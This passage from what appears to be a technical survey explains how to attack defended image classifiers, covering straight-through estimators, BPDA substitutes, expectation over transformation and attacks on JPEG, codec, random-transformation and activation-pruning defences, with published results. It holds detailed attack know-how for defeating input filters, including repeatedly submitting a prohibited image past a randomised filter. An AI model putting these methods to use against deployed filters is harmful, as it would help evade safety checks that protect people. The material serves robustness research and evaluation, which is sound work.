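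The main target was the smallest version of DINOv2, a pretrained image model, with a classifier on top for PascalVOC photographs. It scored 94.89% on clean images. The strongest attack was the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), which randomly flips, rotates or resizes blocks in copies of the image and averages the gradients over those copies. This is meant to make the perturbation more likely to survive preprocessing. With a perturbation budget of 3/255 and 50 steps, SIA cut the model's accuracy to 0.39% when no defense was used.

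Belousov and colleagues then gave the attacker knowledge of the defence. At each step, the attack quantises its input to $K_{\text{attack}}$ levels with probability $p_q$ and passes the gradient straight through the quantisation. They tried five values of $K_{\text{attack}}$ from 3 to 15 and two values of $p_q$ (0.5 and 1.0), and reported the lowest accuracy over the ten combinations.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | SIA without knowledge of the defence | Best SIA with the STE |
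|---|---|---|---|
| Blur only | 90.83% | 69.72% | 67.37% |
| Dithering, $K=3$ | 91.74% | 75.23% | 69.33% |
| Dithering, $K=3$, and blur | 90.83% | 79.55% | 77.33% |
| Dithering, $K=4$ | 93.32% | 55.44% | 45.87% |
| Dithering, $K=4$, and blur | 90.83% | 77.72% | 75.62% |

The STE clearly helps the attacker against dithering alone, by 9.6 points at $K=4$. It can help more with simpler attacks. At $K=10$ without blur, it lowers accuracy under PGD from 41.68% to 21.76%. When blur follows the dithering, the gain shrinks to about two points. Belousov and colleagues conclude that the combination is remarkably resilient and that the blur acts as a second line of defence.

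Belousov and colleagues' own results cast doubt on the attack, so the strength of the defence remains an open question. The attack setting that best matches the defence with $K=3$ and blur is $K_{\text{attack}}=3$ with quantisation at every step. It left accuracy at 89.91%, less than one point below the clean figure, while SIA without any knowledge of the defence reduced it to 79.55%. An attacker who models the defence more faithfully should not do ten points worse than one who ignores it. Belousov and colleagues noticed the same problem on the undefended model, where setting $p_q = 1.0$ raised accuracy under attack from 0.39% to 91.61%. They explain that constant quantisation over-constrains the STE gradients.

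The coarse levels probably contribute. With three levels, neighbouring values are 0.5 apart, more than 40 times the budget of 3/255. If values were evenly spread and simply rounded, the attacker could push only about 2.4% of them across a rounding threshold in the desired direction. The local slope of the loss also poorly predicts how the loss changes when a value jumps by 0.5. The best result against $K=3$ with blur came from $K_{\text{attack}}=12$ and $p_q=0.5$, where the levels are much finer and the attack skips quantisation in about half of its steps.

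A more serious doubt is that the attack may not account for the blur. Belousov and colleagues describe an attack that quantises the input, but they don't mention blurring it. A Gaussian blur is a fixed linear operation, so any white-box attacker can differentiate through it exactly. An attack that leaves it out uses much of its perturbation budget on fine detail that the blur then removes. The first row of the table supports this reading. SIA reduces the network to 0.39% accuracy without the blur, but with blur alone the network keeps 67.37% under the attack that is supposed to account for the defence. PGD through the blur would very probably lower that figure substantially.

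The blur may even make the STE more accurate. Floyd–Steinberg dithering passes its rounding errors to neighbouring pixels, so it roughly preserves the average colour of each small area, and a blur averages over such areas. The dithered and blurred image should therefore be close to the blurred original, so treating the dithering as the identity introduces less error with the blur than without it. A stronger test would run the real dithering and blur on the forward pass, differentiate the blur exactly on the backward pass, and apply the STE only to the dithering.

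## Choosing what to differentiate instead of the blocked component

In backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker picks a differentiable substitute for each component that blocks the gradient. Treating the dithering and the blur separately is one example. The substitute can be an exact reimplementation of the component, a hand-made relaxation, a neural network trained to imitate it, or the identity. The choice of substitute can matter as much as the defence. On one defence, changing only the substitutes gave accuracies under attack of 25%, 36% and 52%.

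### Substituting on the backward pass only

Let $g$ be the blocked component and $s$ a differentiable function that takes the same input and returns an output of the same shape. With $q = g(x)$ as before, BPDA uses

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx J_s(x)^\top \,\nabla_q L(q)\Big|_{q=g(x)}$$

When $s$ is the identity, this is the straight-through estimator (STE). If the component is in the middle of the network, $x$ stands for the activations that reach it, and ordinary backpropagation carries the approximate gradient back to the pixels.

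In code, the attacker replaces $g(x)$ with $s(x) + \mathrm{stop\_gradient}(g(x) - s(x))$. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes a PyTorch toolbox of attacks that includes a ready-made wrapper for this. The user supplies the real component and either a substitute function or a substitute derivative, and using the identity takes one line. Once an attack runs with one substitute, the attacker only has to build another to try it.

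As with the STE, the real component stays in the forward pass so that the attacker evaluates the gradient at the image the classifier will receive. An attacker who uses $s$ in both passes is attacking a different model. Athalye and colleagues tried using $s$ in both passes against two defences. The attack failed completely against PixelDefend, which reconstructs the image with a generative model before classifying it. Against thermometer encoding, it was many times less effective than BPDA. They also found that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary gradient attack, because each step is slightly wrong.

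Athalye and colleagues ask for a substitute whose outputs are close to the component's, but the formula uses only the substitute's derivative, which can be badly wrong even when the outputs match. Suppose a preprocessor crops 20 columns from the left of an image and fills the gap on the right by repeating the last column. On a uniformly grey image, the output equals the input. But output column 50 comes from input column 70, so its gradient belongs to input column 70. Using the identity as the substitute assigns that gradient to input column 50 instead. If the gradient's signs at pixels 20 columns apart are unrelated, about half of the pixel changes help the attack and half hurt it, and to a first approximation they cancel.

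An evaluator can adapt the earlier finite-difference check to test a substitute before running the attack. Take the classifier's gradient $v = \nabla_q L$ at $g(x)$, choose a direction $d$, and compare

$$v^\top J_s(x)\,d \quad\text{against}\quad v^\top\,\frac{g(x+\eta d) - g(x-\eta d)}{2\eta}$$

again with $\eta$ about as large as the attack's own moves. The most useful direction is the one that the attack would take, $d = \mathrm{sgn}(J_s(x)^\top v)$. The left-hand side is then never negative, and the right-hand side shows whether the step really moves $g(x)$ towards a higher loss. For the crop, the identity would give a large number on the left and something near zero on the right.

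### Exact reimplementations

Many preprocessing steps block the gradient only because of their implementation. An image library may resize, pad and normalise a picture with simple arithmetic that the system doesn't record for backpropagation. If the attacker rewrites those steps in a differentiable library, the Jacobian is exact and the attacker needs no approximation.

A differentiable copy takes time to program and may differ from the original. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) compared their differentiable preprocessing with the official version on clean images. The two matched exactly for three model families but differed by up to 0.144 for a fourth, which weakened the gradient search there. Because they scored every finished image with the official version, the mismatch could make them miss successful attacks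 but not count failed attacks as successes.

A perfect copy does not help if the component's own derivative is useless, as with rounding or the rapidly oscillating preprocessor.

### Hand-made relaxations

When a component really is discontinuous, the attacker can write down a similar function that has useful slopes. Thermometer encoding requires something of this kind because the identity has the wrong shape. The defence, by Jacob Buckman and colleagues, turns each pixel value $x$ into $l$ entries, where entry $k$ is 1 if $x > k/l$ and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues relaxed each entry to

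$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\left(\max\left(x - k/l,\; 0\right),\; 1\right)$$

Their paper states that the true encoding is the floor of this expression, where "floor" appears to be a mistake for "ceiling". For $x = 0.66$ and $k = 1$, the expression equals 0.56. Its floor is 0, but the correct entry is 1. Rounding up gives the correct encoding of six ones and four zeros. The mistake doesn't affect the attack, which takes its forward values from the real encoding.

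The relaxation has a slope of 1 for each entry whose threshold lies below $x$, and 0 for the others. The gradient for a pixel is therefore the sum of the classifier's gradients for all the entries that are currently 1. This is fairly crude because it can include entries the attacker can't change. For example, if $x = 0.62$ and the budget is 0.031, the attacker can change only the sixth entry, but the relaxation gives all six equal weight.

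The relaxation's outputs are even less accurate. For 0.66, they are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. The classifier was trained only on ones and zeros, which probably explains why the relaxation did so badly when Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes. It worked very well when they used it only on the backward pass, so a substitute can be useful without closely matching the component's outputs.

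Buckman and colleagues had tested their defence with their own attack, which searches over the discrete encodings. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), that attack reduced the accuracy of a network trained without adversarial examples to 50%. BPDA reduced it to 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full budget.

The stronger version of the defence added adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made during training. BPDA lowered its accuracy from the reported 80% to 30%. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on PGD examples without the encoding, and it kept 47% at the same budget. Athalye and colleagues say the encoded network did worse because Buckman and colleagues trained it against their own comparatively weak attack, so it never adapted to a stronger one.

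For JPEG, the relaxation goes inside the codec. Räber and colleagues credit Richard Shin and Dawn Song with making JPEG differentiable in 2017 and thereby bypassing it as a defence. Only the rounding of the pattern strengths needs softening. For example, the attacker can replace $\mathrm{round}(u)$ with

$$\mathrm{round}(u) + \left(u - \mathrm{round}(u)\right)^3$$

which has a slope of $3(u - \mathrm{round}(u))^2$ between jumps. That is zero in the middle of a rounding interval and 0.75 at its edges. The relaxation therefore gives almost no weight to the fine patterns on which the STE attack wastes part of its budget.

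Räber and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier defended by JPEG compression, with ten steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Both attacks broke the defence. Accuracy fell to 5.19% with Shin and Song's differentiable relaxation of JPEG, and to 10.01% when the identity replaced JPEG in the backward pass.

To write a relaxation, the attacker has to understand the component and decide how much to smooth it. If the relaxation follows the original steps too closely, its slope is nearly zero almost everywhere, which is the problem it was meant to solve. If it is too smooth, its slope no longer reflects which values are close to a jump.

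### Trained substitutes and a random-transformation defence

An attacker who can run the component can train a substitute for it without understanding how it works. The attacker collects the component's inputs and outputs, trains a network to reproduce the outputs, and differentiates that network instead. In 2019 Raff and colleagues used this method to test their defence, Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies a random selection of image transformations in random order. They reported robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training.

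To find out how much of this came from a poor gradient, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022). They attacked it with 40 steps of PGD at 16/255, averaging gradients over the random draws, and varied only the derivative used for the transformations.

| Derivative used for the transformations | BaRT with 26 transformations | BaRT with the 21 differentiable ones |
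|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained networks for most, identity for a few | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for all | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where available, trained networks elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact for all | – | 26.1% |

The trained networks were the weakest choice in both versions, well behind the identity, which needs no training. In the version with 21 transformations, every step has an exact derivative, so the gap between 65.3% and 26.1% comes entirely from replacing derivatives that the attacker could have used directly.

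Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons why the networks may have imitated the transformations poorly. Each network had six small convolutional layers, so an output pixel could depend only on input pixels less than about a dozen pixels away. In an image 224 pixels wide, a crop can move pixels further than that, and such a network could not imitate it however long it was trained. Training may also have stopped at a poor solution even for transformations that the network could represent. Finally, the networks were trained on untransformed photographs, but during the attack they received images already altered by earlier transformations.

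Finally, they suggest that errors multiply, because backpropagation passes through several substitutes in a row and one bad substitute can ruin the result. As a rough illustration, suppose each of five substitutes independently reverses the sign of a fifth of the gradient's entries. Only about 54% of the signs would then be correct, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The experiments don't separate these explanations. Crops alone probably can't explain the result, because the identity also sends a crop's gradient to the wrong place and still did better than the trained networks. Bad training, unfamiliar inputs or compounding must have hurt the networks on transformations that the identity handles reasonably well, such as added noise.

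Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that designers of random-transformation defences use only differentiable transformations, so that others can evaluate the defences reliably. Their table suggests that BaRT would lose very little accuracy under attack by doing this. Under the best attack on each version, accuracy was 25.2% with the five non-differentiable transformations and 26.1% without them. Neither figure is the true worst case, and the same group later attacked a similar defence much more successfully by improving how the attack handles randomness.

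### When the exact gradient is the worst choice

The BaRT results support using exact derivatives, but Räber and colleagues broke a defence for which the component's own gradient was useless to the attack. Substitutes that needed less computation worked, as did more elaborate ones. The defence compressed and decompressed each ImageNet image with a codec before ResNet-50 classified it. All the codecs except JPEG were neural networks, so ordinary backpropagation could run through them. The trained substitute was a U-Net, a convolutional network that returns an image the same size as its input.

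The table gives accuracy at 8/255. For JPEG, the "own gradient" is the one from Shin and Song's relaxation.

| Codec | No attack | Own gradient, 10 steps | Identity, 10 steps | U-Net, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.7% | 3.2% | 0.02% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 0.24% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 9.0% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 6.7% | 32.2% | 8.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 8.6% | 33.6% | 12.1% |
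| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 23.9% | 50.8% | 26.6% |

Hyperprior is the codec whose gradient did no better than random noise in the earlier control, even with the 400 steps that Räber and colleagues used. At 16/255 the noise was slightly more effective, leaving 76.6% accuracy compared with 77.8% for the gradient. The one-line STE attack shows that Hyperprior offers hardly any protection, but an evaluator who had tried only the exact gradient would have concluded that it was an almost perfect defence.

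Räber and colleagues don't say why Hyperprior's gradient fails. The codec may round its compressed code, and the software may pass no gradient through that rounding. PGD would then stay at its random starting point, which is consistent with the results. HiFiC, which they treat as the more realistic counterpart of Hyperprior, doesn't have the problem, so the fault may lie in Hyperprior's implementation rather than in the type of codec. Checking whether the gradient is exactly zero would settle whether this explanation is right. If it is zero, the natural fix is to use an STE for the rounding step alone and exact derivatives everywhere else.

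The ranking reverses for CRDR, a newer codec with an adjustable level of realism. Its own gradient is the strongest of the three, and the U-Net comes close. The identity barely works, which makes sense because a codec that generates new detail is far from the identity.

The unequal numbers of steps distort some of these comparisons. With 100 steps, on a sample of 5,000 images, CRDR's own gradient left 8.9% accuracy at high realism, so its lead over the U-Net is much larger than the table shows. The U-Net's apparent lead on JPEG may be due only to its extra steps, because the relaxation left 0.02% when it ran for 400 steps. At 16/255, the true gradient left 2.5% against high-realism CRDR when it had 100 steps, like the U-Net. With fewer steps it had left 13.9%, against 8.0% for the U-Net, and Räber and colleagues read that difference as a sign that large perturbations increase gradient masking.

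The U-Nets did far better than the networks in the BaRT attack. Each imitated a single deterministic codec, which rarely moves detail far across the image, and a U-Net can draw on a wider area because it works partly at reduced resolution. Training may also have helped, because Räber and colleagues showed the network each batch four times, three of them with added noise. Matching outputs at many nearby points, and not only on clean photographs, constrains the substitute's slopes as well as its values, and the attack uses the slopes. Even so, a U-Net trained to imitate a diffusion model with highly variable outputs did not lower accuracy at 8/255.

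A simplified version of the component can also be a good substitute. Räber and colleagues tested a defence that applies JPEG 50 times in a row. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, an attack with gradients through all 50 rounds left 67.9% accuracy, while an attack with gradients through a single round left 7.1%, close to the 5.5% for a defence with only one round. Adversarial images made with gradients through 25 rounds lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy only from 80.6% to 78.9%, so the apparent robustness came from the gradient rather than the compression. JPEG changes an already compressed image very little, so one round is nearly the same function as 50, and differentiating through only one avoids multiplying the errors of 50 relaxations.

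### Testing the claim about realism

Räber and colleagues define realism as how closely a codec's reconstructions follow the distribution of natural images, which may involve inventing plausible texture to replace what compression removed. Raising CRDR's realism setting raised accuracy under attack, and they argue that realism provides inherent robustness that does not come from gradient masking. In support, they point out that attacks using CRDR's own gradient are the strongest or nearly the strongest against it, and that accuracy falls to almost nothing at large budgets. The loss surface is also no rougher at high realism than at low realism, with standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.33 in the regions they plotted.

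The simplest test is to run the attack for longer. These are their results at 8/255 on 5,000 images:

| Steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| 400 | 1.5% | 6.5% |

Most of the robustness measured with ten steps was due to the attack being short, and accuracy at high realism was still falling between 200 and 400 steps. The two settings start from different clean accuracies, so it's fairer to compare the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. At high realism that share falls from 39% at ten steps to 10% at 400, and at low realism from 19% to 3%. Higher realism therefore makes this attack harder at every length tested, which supports that part of the claim.

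The part about gradient masking is much weaker. The loss surface of the classifier without a codec had a standard deviation of 0.05, about a sixth of the figure for either version of CRDR. Comparing the two versions can show at most that realism adds no extra masking, since both could already have a lot of it.

Another of their experiments suggests that realism does add a little gradient masking. They attacked each version of CRDR with gradients taken at other realism settings. The low-realism version was most vulnerable to its own gradient. The high-realism version was more vulnerable to the gradient from a much less realistic setting, which left 21.2% accuracy, than to its own, which left 24.3%. The difference is small and comes from a single run, but if the high-realism gradient were fully informative, one from another setting would be unlikely to work better. When Räber and colleagues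 applied CRDR several times, gradients through fewer rounds than the defence used were again more effective. They concede that CRDR "still exhibits some gradient masking".

Räber and colleagues also placed CRDR in front of 11 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench. It lowered accuracy for all 11 at every budget, by 5 to 8 percentage points at 8/255. If realistic reconstruction removed adversarial noise on its own, you would expect it to help these models too, or at least to do less damage. They suggest that compression may discard details that robust classifiers rely on, or that these classifiers are overfitted to clean images and PGD noise, but they did not test either explanation.

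### Preprocessors built to defeat the identity

The identity approximation relies on $g(x) \approx x$, so a defender might choose a $g$ that changes the image a lot. In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) sought a randomized, non-differentiable preprocessor that does this while preserving the classifier's predictions.

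Both defences start with Feature Distillation, a version of JPEG with rounding steps suited to neural networks rather than human eyes. One then resizes the image by a random amount and pads it, and the other randomly stretches and squeezes the cells of a grid laid over the image. The resizing defence changed pixel values by a root-mean-square of 0.24 and the grid defence by 0.19, compared with 0.07 for bit-depth reduction. The classifier still labelled about 95% of clean test images correctly.

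Qiu and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet images, targeting a randomly chosen wrong label for each. When they differentiated the identity in place of the whole preprocessor and averaged gradients over 30 random draws, the attack succeeded on 9% of images with resizing and 7% with the grid. Against simpler preprocessors, the identity attack alone succeeded on over 90% of images within 50 rounds.

The argument behind the design applies only to the simplest case of BPDA, the identity version, because other versions don't need $g(x) \approx x$. Once the random values are fixed, resizing an image or stretching a grid only copies or averages pixel values, and both operations have exact derivatives. As with the crop, the identity fails here because it sends the gradient to the wrong pixels. Averaging over more draws doesn't fix this, since every draw contributes a misplaced gradient.

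Qiu and colleagues came close to the right attack themselves. They left out the compression, averaged exact gradients through the random movement of pixels, and tried each resulting image on the full defence. After 10,000 rounds, this attack had succeeded on 90% of images against the grid defence and 89% against the resizing defence. Yet they state in the abstract that the defences keep the success rate of the strongest attacks below 7%.

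The paper dismisses its own attack as impractical because it took almost 20 hours, and adds that repeating the compression makes it slower still. But the attack on the grid defence reached 50% success after only 59 rounds. With compression applied three times, the attack needed more than 10,000 rounds to reach 50%. You would expect this from an attack that ignores the compression on both the forward and backward passes and succeeds only if the perturbation happens to survive it.

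A proper BPDA attack would run the real compression on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it would replace the compression with the identity or a JPEG relaxation and differentiate the pixel movement exactly. Qiu and colleagues did not report such an attack. Repeating the compression would probably add little protection against this attack, since Räber and colleagues broke a 50-round JPEG defence using gradients through a single round.

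### An order for trying the substitutes

These results suggest starting with the cheapest reliable options and training a network only when they fail.

1. Split the blocked component into the smallest parts possible, and differentiate exactly every part that allows it. Crops, resizing, blurs and most colour changes belong here, even when they are random. Compare each reimplemented part with the deployed version.
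2. Use the identity for the parts that remain, provided that their inputs and outputs have the same shape. It takes one line, and any more expensive substitute should do better.
3. Run the random-noise control on each suspect part. If the part's own gradient does no better than noise, try the identity there too, however exact that gradient is.
4. Write a relaxation where the discontinuity is known, such as rounding or a threshold. This becomes necessary when the identity has the wrong shape, and it is worthwhile when many values lie too far from a jump to cross it. For a component that repeats itself, try fewer repetitions as well.
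5. Train a network if nobody can write down what the component does, or if the earlier substitutes fail. The network has to reach at least as far across the image as the component moves pixels. Its training inputs should resemble those it will receive during the attack, including perturbed and partly transformed images.
6. Give every substitute the same number of steps, and raise that number until accuracy stops falling. Then count an image as broken if any of the attacks broke it, because different substitutes may succeed on different images.

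## Attacking randomised defences by averaging gradients

A randomised defence can be differentiable throughout and still stop PGD, because each gradient is specific to one random draw. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced because adversarial images stopped working when the viewing angle changed. EOT optimises the image over a distribution of such changes. An attacker can optimise over a defence's random input transformations in the same way.

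### The objective and the attack loop

Write $g_r$ for the preprocessor with random values $r$, and let $L(q)$ be the classifier's loss on the altered image $q$, as before. The attacker looks for the image within the budget that maximises the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_r[L(g_r(x))]$. The gradient of that objective is

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(g_r(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\nabla_x L(g_r(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(g_{r_i}(x))$$

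The equality exchanges the gradient and the expectation, so the attacker can differentiate the model for one draw at a time and average the results. The approximation replaces the full expectation with $k$ sampled draws. Each iteration of the attack runs as follows:

1. Draw fresh random values $r_1, \dots, r_k$.
2. Run the defended model on $x^t$ once for each draw, and backpropagate each loss to the pixels.
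3. Average the $k$ gradients. Call the result $v^t$.
4. Take the usual PGD step, using the signs of $v^t$.

Swapping the gradient and the expectation is valid for resizing, padding, added noise and other transformations that are smooth functions of the image for each draw. It can fail when the function for a given draw has a jump. For example, rounding after adding uniform noise is the identity on average, but every draw has slope 0, so the averaged gradient is 0 no matter how many draws the attacker takes.

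A defence that is both random and non-differentiable therefore needs BPDA inside the average:

$$v^t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_{s_{r_i}}(x^t)^\top\, \nabla_q L(q)\Big|_{q=g_{r_i}(x^t)}$$

Each substitute $s_{r_i}$ must use the same random values as the real component. If a draw crops 20 columns from the image, its substitute must crop the same 20. If the transformation changes the image only slightly, the identity function may be an adequate substitute. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) combined the straight-through estimator with EOT over ten draws to attack a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. Against this attack, the random, non-differentiable transformations applied to the input no longer made the network more robust.

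### How many draws

Suppose one coordinate of the gradient has mean 0.1 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging $k$ draws keeps the mean and divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{k}$, so halving the noise requires four times as many draws. The average has the right sign with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{k})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This probability is 0.54 for $k=1$, 0.62 for $k=10$ and 0.84 for $k=100$.

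A probability of 0.54 is enough to make progress because an image has thousands of coordinates. If they all behave like this one, a step moves 54% of them the right way and 46% the wrong way, and raises the expected loss 8% as much as a step with perfect signs would. Averaging ten draws increases this to 25%, and averaging a hundred increases it to 68%. Ten draws therefore triple the progress of a step but take ten times the computation, so early in an attack it's more efficient to take more steps than to average more draws.

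Noisy signs weaken the attack more near the edge of the budget, where they keep moving pixels back inward. The next table gives the long-run average displacement of one pixel whose gradient has this mean and noise throughout the attack.

| Draws per step | Step size | Average displacement in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\epsilon/4$ | 26% of the budget |
| 1 | $\epsilon/10$ | 50% |
| 1 | $\epsilon/30$ | 81% |
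| 10 | $\epsilon/10$ | 85% |

Taking smaller steps has much the same effect as averaging more draws, because the image hardly changes between consecutive steps and the errors in their gradients cancel. The two also take a similar amount of computation. Moving the pixel from the centre to the edge takes about 40 steps with ten draws each, or 376 smaller steps with one draw each. This comparison assumes that the gradient's mean stays the same as the image changes, which is only roughly true in a deep network. Using more draws can be faster in practice, because a graphics processor with enough memory can compute them in parallel.

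The number of draws an attack needs depends on the defence. In *DRIFT*, raising the number from 5 to 20 without changing the number of steps lowered robust accuracy by 5.8 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at 4/255 and 8/255. Going from 10 to 20 draws still lowered it by 6.3 points at 8/255, so even the accuracy measured with 20 draws is probably too high. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which transfers adversarial images between defences, five draws worked much better than one, but ten added little and took far longer.

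Averaging removes noise but not bias. The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) exploits this by distorting the model's scores deterministically, so a black-box attacker who averages repeated queries still gets a misleading direction.

Averaging also can't recover the gradient for the draw that the defence will use at test time. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) measured a mean correlation of only 0.17 between EOT gradients and the gradient for that draw, and describes EOT as closer to a transfer attack across random draws. The description is fair, but a low correlation doesn't mean the attack is weak. In the example above, even the exact mean gradient would have a correlation of about 0.1 with the gradient for any single draw. An attacker who doesn't know the draw can only use what the draws have in common,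 and across thousands of pixels that may be enough to fool the model.

### Random resizing and padding

Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed a randomised defence at ICLR 2018. It resizes a 299 by 299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame of zeros. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack optimised the image over a small fixed set of these combinations, and left Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as "computationally impossible".

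Athalye and colleagues found that the attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns, so the perturbation fooled the classifier under those patterns but often not under others. Their EOT attack, which drew new patterns at every step, reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Drawing new patterns takes no more computation than reusing fixed ones, and a sample of patterns is enough to estimate the average.

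Athalye and colleagues counted an image as adversarial only if the defended model misclassified it ten times out of ten. Randomised models need some rule of this kind because they also make occasional mistakes on clean images. If a model gets a clean image wrong 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance of at least one error in ten tries, even without an attack. The ten-out-of-ten rule almost eliminates such false positives, but an image that fools the model 90% of the time would pass only 35% of the time. Another option is to average the model's output over enough draws to make the prediction stable, which took about 150 draws for the purification defence in *Stochastic Security* (2020).

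The right rule for counting an attack as successful depends on what the attacker needs. Someone trying to get one prohibited image past a randomised filter can submit it repeatedly, which would not help against a deterministic filter because it gives the same answer every time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If the model labels an image correctly with probability $p$, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability $1 - p^N$. An image that fools the model only 30% of the time will almost never fool it ten times out of ten, but has a 97% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts.

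### Stochastic activation pruning and its correction

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) adds randomness inside a trained network. In each layer, the defence samples $r$ units with replacement, with larger activations more likely to be picked, and sets the activations of all other units to zero. A unit with probability $p$ of being picked on each draw survives with probability $1-(1-p)^r$. The defence divides each surviving activation by this survival probability to keep its expected value unchanged.

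The defence's proposers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over $k=10$ draws at every step. They also had to fix exploding gradients caused by dividing by survival probabilities near zero. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. When an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the example in all ten of ten trials, accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%.

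This success turned out to be against a weakened copy of the defence. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reported the error. Dhillon had proposed the defence, and Carlini had written the copy. The original averages the network's output over several forward passes, but the copy used only one. To keep clean accuracy at about 83% without the averaging, Carlini had doubled the number of picks from one per unit to two. If all activations in a layer were equal, one pick per unit would remove about 37% of them and two picks about 14%, so the copy was much less random than the original.

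The 2018 attack mostly failed against the correct version. Fewer than half of its targeted attempts succeeded at 0.031, even after more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then checked for the usual warning signs and found that adversarial images made on the undefended network fooled the defended one 70% of the time. Their new attack therefore uses the undefended network as a BPDA substitute, keeping the pruning on the forward pass and leaving it out on the backward pass. It reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

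The gradient from the unpruned network is wrong for every draw, but it is much less noisy. Accepting some bias for less noise also helped in Bengio and colleagues' gate experiment. Dhillon and Carlini don't report whether averaging over more draws would have worked too. They warn that BPDA often makes an attack worse, so an evaluator should run both methods.

### A stronger attack on random transformations

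After showing that BaRT had looked robust partly because of poor substitute gradients, Sitawarin and colleagues asked how strong such a defence could be if every transformation were differentiable. They built one from 33 transformations and tuned it for robustness with Bayesian optimisation, an automated search suited to settings that take a lot of computation to test. The defence makes 20 randomly transformed copies of the image, classifies each and averages the softmax probabilities. Sitawarin and colleagues scored each finished adversarial image ten times with new random values.

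| Attack | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| PGD with plain EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

The new attack changed the loss, the gradient and how each step builds on earlier ones. Plain EOT came within four points of it on CIFAR-10 but revealed almost none of the defence's weakness on Imagenette.

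Plain EOT computes the cross-entropy loss for each copy and averages the losses. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the correct label's logit is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the other labels. If the model misclassifies two of ten copies, giving the correct label a probability of 0.01, and classifies the other eight correctly with a probability of 0.99, the two misclassified copies supply about 96% of the total weight, even though the attack has already succeeded on them. The noise in the averaged gradient therefore depends on which copies happen to be misclassified.

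Sitawarin and colleagues average the logits $F$ over the copies first and maximise a linear loss:

$$\max_{j\neq y} F_j - F_y, \qquad F = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(g_{r_i}(x))$$

The linear loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, and it gives every randomised copy equal weight. The estimate is also unbiased as long as the same wrong label has the highest wrong logit across copies, because the order of averaging and subtraction then doesn't matter. A compromise is to average the softmax probabilities, as the defence does, and take the cross-entropy of the average. This did better than plain EOT in most settings but worse than the linear loss.

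With 200 steps, raising the number of draws from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy under the linear loss from 70.7% to 62.5%. The extra draws did not help plain EOT, where accuracy was 74.8% at 5 draws and 76.1% at 20. More draws only improve the estimate of the objective's gradient, and plain EOT used the wrong objective. Under the linear loss, each doubling of the draws lowered accuracy by about four points, and each doubling of the steps from 200 to 800 lowered it by about the same amount on average.

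The classifiers were ResNets, in which a signal passes through each block of layers and also around it through a skip connection. The attack halved the gradient passing through the blocks, which gave more weight to the gradient from the skip connections. This technique, taken from work on transferring adversarial examples between models, made the gradients from different random draws agree more. Three other transfer techniques weakened the attack.

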